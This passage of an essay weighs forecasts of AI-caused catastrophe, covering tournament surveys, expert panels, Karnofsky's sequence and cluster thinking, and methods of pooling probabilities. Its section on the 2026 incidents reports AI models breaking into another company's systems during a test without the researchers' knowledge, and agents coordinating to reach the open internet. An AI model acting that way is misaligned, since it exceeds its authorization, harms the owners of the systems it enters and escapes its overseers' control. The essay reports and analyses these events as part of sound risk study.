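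Even the three abilities didn't impress every skeptic. James objected that a model might barely have them, might never use them outside a test, and might not harm anyone if it did. He also expected people to respond by working harder on safeguards.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the expected effect for Blake, a skeptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%, who were the median pair on this question. If the answer was yes, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen their gap from 22.7 points to 30.3. If it was no, the gap would narrow to 19.2. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. The expected gap is then:

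22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about 5% less than before, entirely because Yael might be reassured. If the dangerous abilities appeared, the two would be further apart than ever.

### Do the 2026 incidents settle it?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. A Bloomberg article that the Greek site insider.gr republished in September says other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. It also reports, citing OpenAI and METR, that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to gain access to the open internet.

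These incidents are relevant to the 2023 question because the agents reached real systems without authorization. Breaking into a company's systems is a way to acquire resources, and coordinating to get around restrictions is the kind of behavior the concerned group predicted. But for a yes, evaluators must conclude that models can also replicate on their own and avoid deactivation in the wild. The incidents make a yes more likely, but an intrusion during a test doesn't establish either of those abilities.

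On the skeptics' own figures, evidence of this strength should have changed their forecasts very little. If the incidents were five times as likely when the eventual answer is yes as when it is no, a skeptic who had given yes a 1% chance should now give it about 5%. If she would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% after a yes and 0.09% after a no, her overall estimate should rise from 0.10% to about 0.13%. This assumes that the incidents affect her estimate only by changing the probability of a yes.

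Actual skeptics may have reacted more strongly. When they made their forecasts in 2023, the events were still hypothetical, and Carlsmith thinks people in that situation underestimate how strongly they will react later. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they did, but nobody appears to have published a follow-up.

The response to the incidents could also have reassured some people. According to the Bloomberg article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was open to slowing development, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators. James had predicted this kind of reaction, and three of the concerned participants in 2023 had lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

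The 2023 question about alignment researchers halving their estimates now looks more likely to push the camps apart. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers named in the question, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This isn't a probability for 2100, and three of the other four could still halve their estimates.

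### Agreement about capabilities

The best evidence that the same people have changed their minds comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members how important AI would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. A 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. A 9 is comparable to agriculture, and a 10 to the rise of humans.

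Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, and changes in membership can't explain this. But about 74% of these people stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

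The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. In 2022, the median superforecaster in the tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the median expert expected it in 2030. In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median for AI that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was two years earlier than the experts'. For AGI, the medians were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. These dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups thought about 80% likely. To count as AGI, AI had to do better than about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 2022 and 2026 groups had different members, which could explain some of the reversal. Todd thinks superforecasters had underestimated recent progress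 more than experts had, so they would also have had to revise their forecasts more.

The survey ended two months before the July incidents, so it can't show how people responded to them. Also, people who expect AI to have a large impact don't necessarily expect it to be dangerous. About 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

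In 2023 and 2024, most well-known forecasters who have published more than one date for AGI moved their dates earlier. In 2025, several moved them later, as the *AI 2027* team did. Those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 all moved them earlier. They didn't all define AGI the same way, so the direction of each change is more informative than the dates.

A small 2025 survey separates capabilities from risk more clearly. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median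 rose to only 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

The superforecasters' change fits the idea that they respond to demonstrated performance. When participants instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. When participants assumed that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long research tasks, neither group changed its forecast much, because many already expected this to happen by 2027. Carlsmith likewise thinks people should not change their forecasts much in response to an event they already predicted.

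In the same survey, however, superforecasters and experts disagreed about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving in a single year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when asked to assume that progress had become three or ten times as fast, so the gap remained.

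The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change the world enormously. The superforecasters were divided about whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. They had raised similar doubts about Carlsmith's later premises. An energy boom isn't necessarily a catastrophe, and the exact medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates were orders of magnitude apart.

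The 2023 participants had also indicated that more capable AI alone wouldn't bring their estimates closer together. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel math problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. If it happened, the median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned group, nearly the same as their final forecasts without that condition.

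### Estimates of catastrophe

Some prominent researchers now give high estimates in public. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford wonders whether the Hugging Face intrusion explains the sudden attention to such figures. But Hinton has been warning about AI since at least 2023, so these statements don't show that skeptics have changed their minds.

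Panels give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers from May and June 2026. The table compares these answers with forecasts of a similar outcome from the 2022 tournament.

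| AI-caused catastrophe | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Panel experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5% |

The newer expert panel's estimate for 2100 is lower than the 2022 experts' estimate and more than halfway to the superforecasters' old one. This may not mean that experts have become less worried, because the institute asked different people. It recruited some of the 2022 experts through organizations concerned with existential risk, while the newer panel also includes economists and policy specialists.

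A panel's median estimate can shift a lot just because its membership changes. If 30 members put the risk at 20% and 20 put it at 1%, the median is 20%. If 20 more people who say 1% then join, the median falls to 1%. To measure convergence, researchers would need to follow the same experts and superforecasters from before the incidents until after them.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same limitation, and they ask different questions from one another. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a survey from December 2024 in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping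 development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy view whether they put the chance of such an outcome at 1% or 25%.

The institute has also begun publishing forecasts by AI models, which it can collect much more often. On September 10, 2026, after the incidents, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts may be useful, but they don't show whether any human skeptic has changed his mind. The panel problem applies here too, because the institute plans to keep switching to whichever eligible models score highest on a capabilities index.

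Some critics haven't changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction saying that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of two years earlier. They object to how people produce the estimates as well as to how high the estimates are. An incident can show that AI agents will break into real systems without giving forecasters a tested way to turn that fact into a probability of extinction.

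## How can an argument and a base rate be combined?

Someone deciding how much to do about AI may have an argument that the risk is high and a record of past cases that suggests it is low. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of handling such conflicts. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. The less reliable a perspective seems, the less it is allowed to affect the decision.

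Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research toward space colonization. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then lowers both estimates to allow for possible mistakes. She halves the vaccine estimate twice. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and another 95%, leaving 1/8,000 of it. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, as it easily could be if trillions of people might one day live in space. The cluster thinker can do the same calculation, but he treats it as one weak reason to choose the space charity and weighs it against several firmer reasons to choose vaccines.

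The cap applies however large the claim is. The cluster thinker gives a very uncertain argument no more weight for concluding that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another than for concluding that it is ten times as promising. He may not think the conclusion is improbable, and he may not have a probability for it at all, so a survey that asks him for one could misrepresent how he makes decisions.

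### Deciding and exploring

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, partly because one bad guess can ruin a long calculation. Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics had ten conditions, and he gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If one condition actually had a 1 in 100,000 chance, his result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky adds that forgetting a condition usually makes an unusual plan look better than it is. It is less clear that omissions exaggerate a danger, since Carlsmith's six premises may leave out some routes to catastrophe.

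Discounting an argument for possible error doesn't fully solve the problem, because people choose the discount with the same judgment that may have produced the error. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who has reasoned that he should jump from a height. That person would do better to follow a firm rule against strange and drastic actions than to estimate how much the alcohol had distorted his reasoning.

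For exploring ideas, however, Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking, and he thought the world needed more of it. Critics can examine an explicit chain of reasoning, and it can lead to a true conclusion that conventional wisdom would have ruled out. He at first resisted other people's views about the most worrying global catastrophes because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but he came to take them seriously when he learned how much research had gone into them. So a cluster thinker who can't find a flaw in an argument still needs reasons to think it would survive further study, or separate arguments for the same conclusion, before he is persuaded.

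In the comments on the post, Robert Wiblin objected that a cap can hide an important truth. Suppose a charity promoting space colonization already gets the top mark for potential impact, and astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The charity can't get a higher mark, so its ranking stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes but make them in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought following extreme arguments led to clearly irrational choices, not just choices that usually failed.

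Another commenter, Nick Beckstead, worried about a decision in which several reliable but trivial considerations, such as politeness and company policy, outweigh an uncertain chance of a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answered that the cap rises with reliability, so an extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, but a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high. This resolves the meltdown case, but people still have to judge how reliable the argument for AI risk is, which is much of what they disagree about.

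Cluster thinkers can also count the same doubt several times. "It sounds strange," "most people don't believe it" and "past prophets of doom were wrong" may not be three separate perspectives, since people often disbelieve things because they sound strange. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar point about adding a slight variation of an existing model. He also suggested that when two models give high-confidence answers that are far apart, one of them is probably badly wrong and the truth probably isn't in the middle. It makes sense to look for the mistake before combining them.

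### The base rate as a prior

Bayes' rule offers a more exact method. A person starts with the odds that the base rate implies and treats what she has learned about the argument as evidence, *E*:

new odds = base-rate odds × P(E | catastrophe) ÷ P(E | no catastrophe)

Suppose *E* is the fact that the argument still convinces many well-informed people after years of criticism. To use the formula, she has to estimate how much more likely *E* is in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one.

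This ratio is hard to judge because companies would probably still be building powerful agents, and thoughtful people would probably still be worried about them, even if AI were going to turn out to be safe. To move from the skeptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. In terms of the error rates in Alexander's problem with convincing arguments, a reader who accepts 90% of true theses could accept only about 1 in 230 false ones for their acceptance to be evidence that strong.

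The choice of reference class affects this step too. Freitas-Groff's class of threatening inventions consists of inventions that people feared, presumably for reasons that seemed good to them. Someone who starts from that class has already allowed for the existence of a frightening argument, so she should raise her estimate only to the extent that the argument about AI is better than the earlier ones.

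The same rule can combine two people's forecasts if they started from the same probability and then found separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50% and each finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each has found 3 to 1 evidence against the claim, so together they have 9 to 1, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%.

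By this method, forecasts of 20% and 0.12% combine to about 2.9% if both groups started at 1%. If they started at 0.1%, the result is 23%, which is higher than either forecast because the skeptics would have found slight evidence of danger and the concerned group strong evidence. But the two groups in the 2023 study had spent eight weeks exchanging arguments, so they shared much of their evidence. They also started from different places, since one group began with how slowly the world usually changes and the other with what happened to less intelligent species.

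### Averaging the forecasts

A simpler approach is to average the forecasts directly, which researchers call pooling. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds is much lower. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, so the calculation is:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, and 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The arithmetic mean adds half of each forecast, so the concerned group's forecast contributes 10 percentage points and the skeptics' contributes 0.06. Even if the skeptics had forecast zero, the mean would still be 10%. The table shows how much more the lower forecast affects the geometric mean.

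| Lower forecast, pooled with 20% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| One in a billion | 10.0% | 0.002% |

The last row is realistic. On one question, Rosenberg and colleagues compared Riley, who put the risk at 30%, with a skeptic they call Claire, who put it at one in a billion. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 15%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 48,000.

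*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine forecasts when one is roughly correct and nobody knows which. The same reasoning applies to someone who thinks that either the argument for AI risk is sound or the base rate applies. She doesn't have to give them equal weight. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the concerned group is right, her estimate should be about 2.1%. To get below 1%, she would have to put that chance below 4.5%.

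The geometric mean suits people who think both forecasts contain information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities, on the assumption that a careful person wouldn't say 0.12% without strong evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, compare pooling with what an ideal Bayesian would believe after learning other people's opinions. When everyone starts from the same prior, geometric pooling can give the Bayesian answer under certain assumptions. Arithmetic averaging can't do this under standard assumptions, except in trivial cases.

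Geometric pooling also gives consistent results when new evidence arrives. Suppose both groups see a demonstration that multiplies their odds by ten. Geometric pooling gives about 15% whether they pool before or after seeing it, while the arithmetic mean gives 53% if they pool before and 36% if they pool after.

But the geometric method has an inconsistency of its own. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The pooled probability of each event is about 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. Rescaling them fixes the total, but then the estimate for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. A single careless forecaster can also pull the geometric mean almost to zero.

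You can't tell from the numbers alone whether to trust an extreme forecast. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replied with an example in which the forecasts are the same but the tenth person is right. The question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence that it is extremely unlikely, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the coronavirus, and says 1 in 10.

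### Tests of pooling

Researchers can test pooling methods on questions with known answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that the arithmetic mean often beats more sophisticated methods, because those tend to fit noise in past data. However, the arithmetic mean is usually slightly less accurate than the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and its average squared error was about 5% lower on 847 resolved Metaculus questions.

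Many researchers also move the average closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that this has improved many simple averages. It helps because people with different pieces of evidence are each more cautious than they would be if they could see all of it. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average of different forecasts is never the best way to combine them, because it doesn't bring together what the forecasters know.

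Extremizing would move the pooled estimate toward the skeptics' estimate. Raising the pooled odds of 0.0173 to the power of 1.5, for instance, lowers the estimate from 1.7% to about 0.2%. But the two groups had already shared their arguments, so the usual reason for extremizing is weak here. Extremizing also gave mixed results on the Metaculus questions.

These tests are weak evidence for 1.7% over 10%. The Metaculus data included no probabilities below 1%, and most tests combine forecasts from many people rather than from two opposed camps. Like superforecasters' Brier scores, success on ordinary questions is little evidence of how to treat a forecast of 0.12%.

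### How much does the choice matter?

The choice of average matters little for deciding whether to worry at all. If a catastrophe would kill nearly all of the world's 8 billion people, a 10% risk means about 800 million expected deaths and a 1.7% risk means about 136 million. Even the skeptics' 0.12% means about 10 million.

Some of the skeptics thought a low risk could still be serious. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that the skeptics considered a 1% risk high. Another called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes." A third put the other group's label, "risk-concerned," in scare quotes because they considered themselves concerned too, even though they gave extinction by 2100 a far lower probability than some others did. These few remarks don't establish how common the view was, but they show that a person can distrust the argument and still want something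 done.

The choice matters more for measures that do serious harm. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk, but would cause 20 million deaths by delaying medical advances. If the risk is 10%, the rule would save about 80 million lives in expectation and be worthwhile, but if the risk is 1.7%, it would save about 14 million and do more harm than good. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean for decisions like this, because expected losses are proportional to the probability. That is a reason to use the right probability, but it doesn't show that the right probability is 10%.

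### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by enormous stakes can lead to absurd decisions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic if you give him $5. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation, which is better than any charity could do with $5. If you lower the probability, he can promise to save more lives. Wiblin thought that people who rely only on sequence thinking are vulnerable to this. A skeptic might say that people who warn about AI make the same demand, with human extinction as the stake.

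The comparison is fair for someone like Claire, whose one in a billion amounts to about eight expected deaths. It is much less convincing at probabilities of 1% or more. People often act on risks of that size, and few would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The people alive today are enough to justify a large effort without counting future generations, and their number is fixed, whereas the mugger can always promise more lives.

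Karnofsky's cap depends on how reliable an estimate is, not on how small it is, so a cluster thinker could refuse to act on a 1% estimate that came entirely from guesses about a long argument. The case for refusing is weaker when people who doubt such arguments arrive at a similar figure, as the superforecasters did when they estimated a 1% chance that all of Carlsmith's premises are true.

Even when a risk is not tiny, the chance that one person's action prevents it may be. If the risk is 1%, a single donation might lower it by only one part in a trillion, which would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. A government that could lower the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save about 8 million lives in expectation. Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities could therefore support the government's effort but decline to donate, without being inconsistent.
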